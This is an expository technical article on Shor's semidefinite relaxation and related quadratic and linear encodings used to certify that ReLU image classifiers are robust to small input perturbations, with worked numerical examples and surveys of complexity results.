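# Shor's semidefinite relaxation for verifying ReLU networks

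## The verification problem and the mathematics it needs

Shor's semidefinite relaxation bounds the best value of a hard quadratic optimization problem by solving an easier, convex one. It is named after the mathematician Naum Shor and predates deep learning. Applied to a neural network, it can prove that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Image classifiers often lack this property, so an attacker can change the label by altering each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Defences supported only by experiments have a poor record, whereas a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) cite one defence that lasted five days and seven from a single 2018 conference that one group of attackers broke. Their paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, brought Shor's relaxation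 to ReLU networks of any depth.

The property to be proved must be stated mathematically. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define exactly when a picture shows a dog, but "small changes to this picture do not change its label" has a precise meaning.

### Networks, input boxes and the worst-case margin

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Write x for the input vector and set z⁽⁰⁾ = x. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾, adds a bias vector b⁽ⁱ⁾, and replaces every negative coordinate by zero:

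s⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  z⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(s⁽ⁱ⁾, 0),  for i = 1, …, L.

The function max(s, 0) is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Its input s is the neuron's pre-activation, and its value z is the neuron's output. After the last hidden layer, the network computes a score fⱼ(x) = cⱼᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ + dⱼ for each class j and outputs the class with the highest score. In an example from Bollig, a network with three hidden neurons computes the larger of x₁ and x₂. The neurons compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂, 0) and max(−x₂, 0), and the network adds the first two outputs and subtracts the third.

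The input box is the set of allowed inputs x, where each coordinate xⱼ lies between a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ. Usually the box surrounds a clean image x̄, with l = x̄ − ε and u = x̄ + ε for some small ε. Let y* be the right class and y a wrong one. The worst-case margin of y is the largest value of f_y(x) − f_y*(x) over the box. If this margin is negative for every wrong class, the network assigns every input in the box to y*, so it is robust on that box. Verifying a ten-class classifier therefore involves nine maximization problems for each image.

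Raghunathan and colleagues write each of these as a maximization over all the activations at once (they leave out the biases for simplicity):

maximize (c_y − c_y*)ᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ + d_y − d_y*
subject to z⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, 0) for i = 1, …, L, and l ≤ z⁽⁰⁾ ≤ u.

The extra variables do not change the optimum, because the input determines their values. They make the objective linear, and the only difficult part of the remaining constraints is the max. Each of these constraints involves a single neuron and the layer that feeds it, so a method can replace them one by one.

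### Why the exact answer is expensive

At any given input, a neuron is either active, with s ≥ 0 and z = s, or inactive, with s ≤ 0 and z = 0. Fixing this choice for every neuron leaves only linear equations and inequalities, so the maximization becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. But N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, each with its own linear program.

In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) used these patterns to show that the problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The problem is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given set, and the pattern of active neurons serves as the proof. Katz and co-workers had earlier proposed the input itself as the proof, but had not bounded the number of digits needed to write it down. Sälzer and Lange supplied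 that bound.

The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that this holds even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph with positive or negative whole-number edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input xᵢ per vertex and two hidden neurons per edge, max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) and max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0), whose outputs add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output layer multiplies each of these sums by the weight of its edge and adds the results. With xᵢ = 1 on one group and 0 on the other, the output equals the total weight of the edges between the groups. For a graph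 with three vertices and edge weights 1, 1 and −3, isolating the vertex where the two positive edges meet gives an output of 2.

Conversely, a positive output anywhere implies a split with positive weight, because every input is a non-negative combination of such group patterns (some with 0 and −1 in place of 1 and 0) and the network acts linearly on that combination. The network has no biases, so halving the input halves the output. A positive output at any input therefore implies positive outputs arbitrarily close to the origin, and shrinking the input box does not make the problem easier. All of this holds even with one hidden layer and one output.

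Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case. The naive exact method solves a linear program on every region of input space where the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n neurons per layer, its running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d). They showed that this is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit and a network with one hidden layer, the exponent is 784.

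A single bad input proves that a network is not robust, but a robust network may have no comparably short proof of its robustness. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies several versions of the robustness question as co-NP-complete when distances are measured so that the neighbourhoods are boxes. Short certificates therefore cannot exist for every robust network unless NP = co-NP, which few theorists expect. Any bound that a computer can find in polynomial time must also be too loose for some robust network, unless P = NP.

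These theorems describe the worst case, and trained networks are not designed to be worst cases. In practice, exact verification had a mixed record around the time the semidefinite method appeared. Salman, Yang and colleagues report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons. They add that a newer exact method could handle medium-sized networks but was much slower on those trained normally than on those trained with verification in mind.

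### What a bound can and cannot decide

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a network that some allowed input can fool. It is complete if it also settles every case given enough time, and incomplete if it may fail to certify a robust network. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) describes complete methods as exhaustive searches for a counterexample that use bounds to discard regions where none can exist. Branch-and-bound verifiers work this way. The running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

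An incomplete method typically computes an upper bound U on the worst-case margin. If U = −0.2, the right class stays ahead of the wrong one by at least 0.2 on the whole box, which verifies the network for that pair of classes. If U = 0.4, either some allowed input changes the answer or the bound is too loose, and U alone doesn't show which. Evidence that the network is not robust has to come from an attack, which searches for a concrete input with a positive margin. Finding one proves that the network is not robust, but a failed search is inconclusive.

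Convex relaxation is the standard way to produce such a U. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Maximizing a linear function over a convex set is usually tractable, because every local maximum is also a global one. The graph of the ReLU is not convex, because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, ½). A convex relaxation replaces the feasible set with a larger, convex one. The larger set still contains every combination of activations that the network can produce, so its maximum is at least the true one, which makes the method sound. It also contains combinations that no input produces, so the bound may be loose. The difference between the relaxed maximum and the true one is the relaxation gap, and a relaxation with zero gap is exact.

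### The triangle relaxation

The simplest good relaxation treats each neuron separately. Suppose that bounds l ≤ s ≤ u on the pre-activation are known, with l below 0 and u above 0. Over this range the graph of the ReLU consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

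The boundary of the last inequality is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). No relaxation is needed when u ≤ 0, because the neuron is always inactive and z = 0, or when l ≥ 0, because it is always active and z = s. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a short proof that no convex set smaller than the triangle contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Imposing the triangle on every neuron turns verification into a linear program, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes as small and relatively easy to solve in practice. Salman and colleagues credit the triangle formula to Ehlers (2017).

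Interval arithmetic is enough to find the bounds l and u for the first hidden layer, where a neuron with weights wₖ has a pre-activation within ε·Σ|wₖ| of its value at the clean image. For deeper layers, one can repeat the calculation layer by layer or solve a smaller relaxation for each neuron. The tightness of the bounds matters a good deal because they determine the triangle's largest error, which occurs at s = 0, where the triangle rises above the true graph by −lu/(u − l). This error is ½ when l = −1 and u = 1, and doubling both bounds doubles it.

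A contrived example shows how such errors prevent a proof. A network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both compute max(x, 0), with outputs z and z′. The wrong class scores z and the right class scores z′ + 0.25. The two outputs are always equal, so the wrong class's margin over the right class is always −0.25 and the network is robust. But the triangle relaxation constrains each neuron separately, so at x = 0 it allows z = ½ and z′ = 0. This gives an upper bound of +0.25 on the margin, which is too high to certify robustness.

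In experiments on real networks that took more than 22 CPU-years, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound available to any method that relaxes one activation constraint at a time. For ReLU networks, this means solving the triangle linear program exactly. They compared the results with faster approximations and with attacks. The exact bounds were only slightly better than the faster ones, and the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the perturbation that the faster method could certify. They called this a convex relaxation barrier. It applies only to methods that relax each activation constraint separately, and they explicitly place the semidefinite relaxation, which constrains neurons jointly, outside their framework.

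### Four tools from optimization

A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it meets any of the following conditions, which are equivalent:

- all its eigenvalues are at least zero;
- the quadratic form vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v;
- M is a table of inner products: there are vectors a₁, …, aₙ such that the entry in row i and column j is aᵢ · aⱼ.

M ⪰ 0 means that M is positive semidefinite. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and t off the diagonal has eigenvalues 1 + t and 1 − t, which are both nonnegative exactly when −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. For the same values of t, and no others, the quadratic form v₁² + 2tv₁v₂ + v₂² is never negative, and the matrix entries are the inner products of two unit vectors whose angle has cosine t. In general, a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q is positive semidefinite exactly when p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and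 q² ≤ pr.

A quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are at most quadratic in the variables. An example is "maximize 3x subject to x² = x", where the constraint allows only x = 0 and x = 1. Because QCQPs can express such on-or-off choices, they are NP-hard in general.

A semidefinite program, or SDP, maximizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix X, subject to linear equations and inequalities in those entries and the condition X ⪰ 0. For example, one SDP maximizes X₁₂ subject to X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 1 and X ⪰ 0, and by the calculation above its maximum is 1. The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, because the quadratic form of an average of two matrices is the average of their quadratic forms. Under mild conditions, solvers can therefore approximate the optimum to any desired accuracy in polynomial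 time. Linear programs are the special case in which X is diagonal.

Lagrange multipliers turn a problem's constraints into a bound on its optimal value. Consider the problem of maximizing x subject to 1 − x² ≥ 0. For any multiplier λ > 0, the term λ(1 − x²) is non-negative at every allowed x, so x ≤ x + λ(1 − x²). The maximum of the right-hand side over all real x is λ + 1/(4λ), which is therefore an upper bound on the original problem. The bound is 1.25 when λ = 1 and 1, the true maximum, when λ = ½. A poor choice of multiplier weakens the bound but never makes it false. A problem with several constraints has one multiplier for each, which must be non-negative for an inequality written as above but can have either sign for an equation. The argument does not require the original problem to be convex.

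## Writing a ReLU network as quadratic constraints

The semidefinite method first rewrites each ReLU exactly, using equations and inequalities of degree at most two, and then relaxes the problem. The triangle relaxation instead replaces each ReLU with a looser set from the start.

### Three constraints for one neuron

For a neuron with pre-activation s and output z, Raghunathan and colleagues replace z = max(s, 0) with

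z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z(z − s) = 0.

The two descriptions are equivalent for all real numbers s and z. If z = max(s, 0), then z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z equals either 0 or s, so z(z − s) = 0. Conversely, suppose the three constraints hold. Since the product is zero, z = 0 or z = s. If z = 0, then z ≥ s gives s ≤ 0, so max(s, 0) = 0 = z. If z = s, then z ≥ 0 gives s ≥ 0, so max(s, 0) = s = z.

The inequality z(z − s) ≤ 0 can replace the equation z(z − s) = 0, as Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023) note in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*. The linear constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s make both factors non-negative, so the inequality holds only when their product is zero.

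Both linear constraints are needed. The quadratic equation alone holds everywhere on the lines z = 0 and z = s. At s = 1 it allows the false value z = 0 as well as the correct z = 1, and only z ≥ s rules out the false one. At s = −1 it allows the false value z = −1 as well as the correct z = 0, and only z ≥ 0 rules out the false one. The quadratic inequality alone is weaker than the equation because it also allows every point between the two lines, such as s = 1 and z = ½.

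Adding more products would not fix this. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied constraints made of squares and products, with no linear or constant terms. Such an expression has the same value at (s, z) and (−s, −z), so any constraint of this kind that the ReLU satisfies also holds for the "flipped ReLU" −max(−s, 0), which leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. They proved that only the ReLU and the flipped ReLU satisfy all these constraints. Adding z ≥ 0 rules out the flipped ReLU.

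### The input box as a quadratic constraint

The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on an input coordinate are linear already, but Raghunathan and colleagues write them as a single quadratic inequality:

(x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0,  or equivalently  x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u are equivalent to the quadratic constraint (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. A product of two numbers is at most zero exactly when one factor is at most zero and the other is at least zero. Since x − u is never larger than x − l, this means x − u ≤ 0 ≤ x − l. For a box of radius ε around a clean value x̄, the constraint becomes (x − x̄)² ≤ ε².

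The quadratic form of the bounds is needed for Shor's relaxation, though it adds nothing to the exact problem. The relaxation treats x² as a separate variable that is only loosely tied to x, and the linear bounds do not limit that variable from above. Without an upper limit, the relaxed outputs of the neurons could grow with it, and the resulting bound on the network's output would be useless. The quadratic form provides this limit. With l = 0.4 and u = 0.6, for instance, the variable can be at most 0.26 when x = 0.5, close to the true value of 0.25.

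Hidden neurons can have the same kind of constraint. If a neuron's output z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u, then z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) imposes this constraint at every layer. The bounds follow from the input box and the ReLU constraints, so they are redundant in the exact problem, but they can tighten the relaxation. They must be bounds on the output, not the pre-activation, because a neuron whose pre-activation lies between −3 and −1 outputs 0, which is outside that interval.

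### The whole network as one QCQP

Applying the three constraints to every neuron gives the QCQP for a network with L hidden layers. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

maximize (c_y − c_y*)ᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ + d_y − d_y*
subject to, for i = 1, …, L:
 z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0,
 z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,
 z⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊙ (z⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0,
and z⁽⁰⁾ ⊙ z⁽⁰⁾ ≤ (l + u) ⊙ z⁽⁰⁾ − l ⊙ u.

Ueda and colleagues state the problem in this form, including the biases, but they minimize the right class's lead, while this version maximizes the wrong class's lead. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) still start from the one-layer version of this formulation in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*.

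One of the networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Its QCQP has 1,134 variables, 700 linear inequalities, 350 ReLU equations and 784 input constraints. Every quadratic term is the square of one variable or the product of two variables in neighbouring layers. The input constraints are convex, so all the non-convexity comes from the ReLU equations.

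Some of those equations may be unnecessary. If bounds show that a neuron is inactive on the whole input box, its output is zero and the neuron can be removed from the problem. Ueda and colleagues find and remove such neurons using bounds from α-CROWN, a fast method that passes linear bounds through the network. They point out that α-CROWN cannot find every inactive neuron, and that finding them all would be almost as hard as the original problem. If a neuron is always active, the linear formula for s can replace z everywhere. This substitution loses nothing here, but it creates products between layers that are not neighbours.

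The QCQP is an exact reformulation of the verification problem, so it is just as hard to solve. Its feasible points are the forward passes of allowed inputs, and its optimal value is the worst-case margin.

### A numerical check

Consider a network with two inputs, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

s₁ = x₁ − 2x₂,  s₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  s₃ = z₁ − 3z₂ − 0.4.

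The wrong class scores z₃ and the right class always scores 2, so the margin is z₃ − 2. Because z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ is at least 0, z₃ never exceeds 1.6. It reaches 1.6 at x = (1, −0.5). The worst-case margin is therefore −0.4, so the network is robust.

The input x = (0.6, −0.2) satisfies the two box constraints, since 0.36 ≤ 0.6 and 0.04 ≤ 0.25. The first layer's pre-activations are s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.6, which give z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The last neuron then has s₃ = z₃ = 0.6. The first row of the table checks this forward pass. Each other row changes one first-layer output and recomputes z₃ correctly from the changed value, so any violation occurs at the altered neuron.

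| Change | z ≥ 0 | z ≥ s | z(z − s) = 0 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | holds | holds | holds | −1.4 |
| z₁ = 0 instead of 1 | holds | fails, 0 < 1 | holds | −2 |
| z₂ = 0.2 instead of 0 | holds | holds | fails, 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 | −2 |
| z₂ = −0.6 instead of 0 | fails | holds | holds | 0.4 |

Each alteration violates a different constraint and satisfies the rest. Without z ≥ 0, the false point in the last row would be feasible and the maximum would be at least 0.4, so the verifier could not certify the network even though it is robust.

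### Positive and negative parts

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, use a second exact encoding. They describe each neuron by its positive part z and its negative part, written r here, where r = z − s. An active neuron has z = s and r = 0, and an inactive one has z = 0 and r = −s. In the numerical example, the neuron with s₂ = −0.6 has positive part 0 and negative part 0.6. The constraints for layer i become

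z⁽ⁱ⁾ − r⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  z⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0,  r⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0,  z⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊙ r⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0.

With r = z − s, the constraint z ≥ s becomes r ≥ 0, and z(z − s) = 0 becomes zr = 0. Replacing r with z − s everywhere restores the first encoding.

The split adds one variable per neuron, but it makes every neuron variable non-negative. The product of any two is therefore also non-negative, even across different neurons or layers. These inequalities follow automatically in the exact problem but not after relaxation, and the doubly non-negative relaxation adds them back. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same encoding for that reason. Brown and colleagues also used the encoding to compare earlier semidefinite methods, by rewriting each in the same variables and listing the constraints it included or left out.

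The split also simplifies squares. Since s = z − r and zr = 0, it follows that s² = z² + r². *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses this for a layer whose pre-activations lie in a Euclidean ball of radius ρ around a point ŝ. The condition Σ(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² ≤ ρ² becomes

Σ [zⱼ² + rⱼ² − 2ŝⱼ(zⱼ − rⱼ) + ŝⱼ²] ≤ ρ²,

which contains no product of two different variables.

### Zero-one variables

Mixed-integer verifiers give each neuron an explicit switch. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the variable a is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Given bounds l ≤ s ≤ u with l < 0 < u, the encoding is

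z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ ua,  z ≤ s − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s gives z = s. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0. The only nonlinear constraint is that a must be 0 or 1, which a solver handles by branching on the two cases. A neuron that is active or inactive throughout the box needs no binary variable.

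The quadratic encoding is correct for every real s and needs neither the switch nor the bounds l and u. The mixed-integer encoding uses these bounds as coefficients. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the strength of the mixed-integer formulation depends heavily on them.

The two encodings also lead to different relaxations. Relaxing the products gives the semidefinite program. Relaxing the switches, so that a may take any value between 0 and 1, gives the triangle linear program. As a grows, the limit ua on z rises and the limit s − l(1 − a) falls, so the largest allowed z occurs where they meet, at a = (s − l)/(u − l). There z = u(s − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation.

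Wang and colleagues give another exact description of the ReLU, which also expresses the switch a with quadratic constraints: a(a − 1) = 0, (a − ½)s ≥ 0 and z = as. A positive s forces a = 1 and a negative s forces a = 0. At s = 0, either value of a gives z = 0.

### Constraints that only describe a property

Not every method that uses quadratic constraints encodes the activation function exactly. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe activation functions by properties such as bounded values or bounded slope. The ReLU, for example, never decreases and never rises more steeply than slope 1. For two neurons with pre-activations s and s′ and outputs z and z′, this property reads

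(z′ − z)(z′ − z − (s′ − s)) ≤ 0.

The sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the straight line z = s/2 also satisfy this inequality. A proof that uses only this inequality would therefore hold for a network with any of these functions in place of the ReLU. It is sound, but usually weaker than a proof that uses the exact definition of the ReLU. The advantage is that the same approach works for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which no finite set of quadratic constraints describes exactly but whose slope is easy to bound.

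For ReLU networks, Fazlyab and colleagues combine the three exact constraints, which they credit to Raghunathan and colleagues, with the slope inequality for pairs of neurons, including pairs in different layers. Every forward pass satisfies the added inequalities, so they leave the exact problem unchanged, but they can tighten its relaxation. The exact constraints also extend to activation functions of the form max(αs, βs), such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. The constraints become z ≥ αs, z ≥ βs and (z − αs)(z − βs) = 0.

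### Which inputs, layers and specifications fit

Changing the set of allowed inputs changes only the constraints on z⁽⁰⁾. Raghunathan and colleagues note that any set described by linear and quadratic constraints can be used. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε around a clean image x̄, the single constraint Σ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² ≤ ε² replaces the separate constraints on the pixels. An ellipsoid can also be described by a single quadratic constraint.

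Brown and colleagues allow any bounded polytope, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Fazlyab and colleagues turn such inequalities into quadratic constraints by multiplying them in pairs, as the box constraint multiplies x − l ≥ 0 by u − x ≥ 0. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, the quadratic constraints also hold at any point that violates every linear inequality, so the description is exact only if no such point exists. No such point exists for a box, because no number is both below l and above u.

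Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, need no new constraints. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, which is a linear operation, so a matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ with many zeros and repeated entries can represent it. For a 3-by-3 filter that maps a 28-by-28 image to another of the same size, the matrix has 784 rows with at most nine non-zero entries each. But Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that unrolling large convolutional networks this way produced semidefinite programs too large for standard solvers.

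The property to be proved can also vary. The worst-case margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and any condition of the form "this weighted sum of the outputs is at least d" is also linear in that layer. When a specification has several such conditions, Brown and colleagues check each one separately. Fazlyab and colleagues also allow quadratic specifications that involve both the input and the output, such as requiring a controller's output to stay inside an ellipsoid.

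### All wrong classes in one problem

The QCQP above concerns one wrong class, so with a hundred classes each image needs 99 of them. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They add a variable βⱼ for each wrong class j, which is 1 for the class under attack and 0 for the others. With the signs used here, their problem is

maximize Σⱼ βⱼ(cⱼᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ + dⱼ) − (c_y*ᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ + d_y*)
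subject to the same network and input constraints, Σⱼ βⱼ = 1 and βⱼ² = βⱼ for every wrong class j.

The last two conditions select exactly one wrong class. The objective is now quadratic because it contains products of βⱼ with the outputs of the last hidden layer.

Boyer and colleagues prove that the optimal value equals the largest of the separate worst-case margins. For any fixed input, the best choice of β selects the wrong class with the highest score, so maximizing over the inputs too gives the worst margin over all wrong classes. If two wrong classes have worst-case margins of −0.4 and −0.1, the combined problem has the value −0.1, which certifies the image against both because it is negative.

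Bounds on the scores can shrink the problem beforehand. If the highest possible score of one wrong class is no greater than the lowest possible score of another, the first class can be left out, because the second scores at least as high at every allowed input. The combined problem is still exact and non-convex, and Boyer and colleagues say that solving it directly is impractical even for small networks, so they also relax it to a semidefinite program.

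## Lifting the quadratic problem to a matrix and dropping the rank condition

The network's QCQP is linear except for squares and products of two variables. Shor's relaxation replaces each of these with a new variable, which makes the problem linear, and then enforces only part of the relationship between the new variables and the old ones.

### Shor's step on a general QCQP

Take a QCQP in the variables y₁, …, yₙ. Stack them under a 1 to form the vector v = (1, y₁, …, yₙ), and let P = vvᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢvⱼ. This lifted matrix has the constant 1 in its top left corner, the variables in the rest of its first row and column, their squares on the diagonal and the mixed products elsewhere. Write P[y₁y₂] for the entry that stands for y₁y₂ and P[y₁] for the one that stands for y₁. Then, for example,

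(y₁ − y₂)² − 3y₁ + 2 = P[y₁²] − 2P[y₁y₂] + P[y₂²] − 3P[y₁] + 2.

The left side is quadratic in the variables, but the right side is linear in the entries of P. The same works for any quadratic function. Its coefficients form a symmetric matrix A, and its value is vᵀAv = ⟨A, P⟩, the sum of all the products AᵢⱼPᵢⱼ. A QCQP that maximizes vᵀA₀v subject to vᵀAₖv ≤ 0 for k = 1, …, m therefore becomes

maximize ⟨A₀, P⟩
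subject to ⟨Aₖ, P⟩ ≤ 0 for k = 1, …, m, P[1] = 1, P ⪰ 0 and rank P = 1.

A matrix has rank one if it is not zero and all its rows are multiples of a single row. The two problems are equivalent, as Fujie and Kojima (1996) explain in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxation for Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*. Every positive semidefinite matrix of rank one has the form wwᵀ. If its top left entry is 1, the first entry of w is 1 or −1, and flipping the sign of w if necessary gives a vector v whose first entry is 1.

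The rank condition is now the only non-convex constraint. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) each give a matrix of rank one, but the average of the two matrices has rows (1, ½) and (½, ½) and rank two. Shor's relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps everything else, which gives a semidefinite program.

Dropping the rank condition can loosen the bound, as a one-variable example shows. The problem is to maximize x subject to x² = x and x ≤ 0.7. Only x = 0 satisfies both constraints, so the true maximum is 0. In the lifted problem, X replaces x², and the constraints are X = x, x ≤ 0.7 and X ≥ x². The last constraint is equivalent to requiring the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X) to be positive semidefinite. The point x = X = 0.7 satisfies all three constraints, because 0.7 ≥ 0.49, so the relaxed maximum is 0.7.

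If a matrix is an average of lifted matrices from feasible points, its objective value is the same average of their objective values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A relaxation gap can therefore arise only from a matrix that isn't such an average. The matrix with x = X = 0.7 is an average of the matrices for x = 0 and x = 1, but x = 1 violates the constraint x ≤ 0.7.

Fujie and Kojima also showed that if P satisfies the lifted version of a convex quadratic constraint, the values in the first column of P satisfy the original constraint. In the example, x² ≤ x is convex and still forces x to lie between 0 and 1, while the non-convex half, x² ≥ x, no longer restricts x. More generally, they proved that if some positive definite matrix satisfies every lifted inequality strictly, the relaxation has the same optimum as the problem constrained by all the convex quadratic inequalities that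 are non-negative combinations of the original constraints.

The outcome therefore depends on how the constraints describe the feasible set. Fujie and Kojima recommend replacing linear inequalities with convex quadratic ones where possible, as the quadratic form of the input box does.

### Where the step comes from

Fujie and Kojima trace the method to Shor's 1987 paper "Quadratic optimization problems". Shor searched for the best Lagrange multipliers instead of the best matrix, and the two searches are dual semidefinite programs. Fujie and Kojima credit the first semidefinite relaxation of a combinatorial problem to László Lovász, who in 1979 bounded the size of the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Lovász and Alexander Schrijver later developed such relaxations for problems with zero-one variables, and Fujie and Kojima extended that construction to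 general quadratic problems. *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, a handbook chapter by Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye, surveys many tractable bounds for such problems and shows that each is equivalent to a Lagrangian bound on a suitably written problem.

One way to rewrite a problem is to add constraints that already follow from the others. Shor (1992) improved bounds this way in *Dual estimates in multiextremal problems*. The bounds on hidden neurons in the verification SDP are constraints of the same kind.

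The step's best-known application is the maximum cut problem, which involves splitting a graph's vertices into two groups to maximize the total weight of the edges between them. Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), give each vertex a variable yᵢ equal to 1 or −1, so that an edge of weight w contributes w(1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2. Lifting replaces yᵢyⱼ with Pᵢⱼ, so yᵢ² = 1 becomes Pᵢᵢ = 1. In a triangle whose edges have weight 1, no split cuts more than two edges, but the relaxation allows −½ in every off-diagonal entry of P, which gives a total of 3 · ¾ = 2.25.

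Goemans and Williamson proved that, when the weights are non-negative, the true maximum is always at least 0.87856 times the relaxed maximum. Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no such constant can hold for all ReLU networks, and a small gap on one network must be due to properties of that network.

### The program for one hidden layer

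For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, Raghunathan and colleagues apply the step to v = (1, x, z), where x is the input and z the vector of hidden outputs. The lifted matrix has d + m + 1 rows and these blocks:

| Block | Shape | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| P[1] | 1 × 1 | the constant 1 |
| P[x] | d × 1 | the inputs |
| P[z] | m × 1 | the hidden outputs |
| P[xxᵀ] | d × d | squares of inputs and products of two inputs |
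| P[xzᵀ] | d × m | products of an input and a hidden output |
| P[zzᵀ] | m × m | squares of hidden outputs and products of two hidden outputs |

Let W and b be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and let c = c_y − c_y* be the difference between the output weights of the wrong class and those of the right class. With diag(·) for the diagonal of a matrix, the program is

maximize cᵀP[z] + d_y − d_y*
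subject to
 P[z] ≥ 0,
 P[z] ≥ W P[x] + b,
 diag(P[zzᵀ]) = diag(W P[xzᵀ]) + b ⊙ P[z],
 diag(P[xxᵀ]) ≤ (l + u) ⊙ P[x] − l ⊙ u,
 P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0.

The objective and each neuron's two linear inequalities are the same as in the QCQP and use only the first column of P. The equation is the lifted form of zⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ) = 0 for each neuron j. Substituting sⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ gives P[zⱼ²] = Σₖ Wⱼₖ P[xₖzⱼ] + bⱼ P[zⱼ]. The inequality for diag(P[xxᵀ]) comes from the input box and bounds the entries that represent squared inputs.

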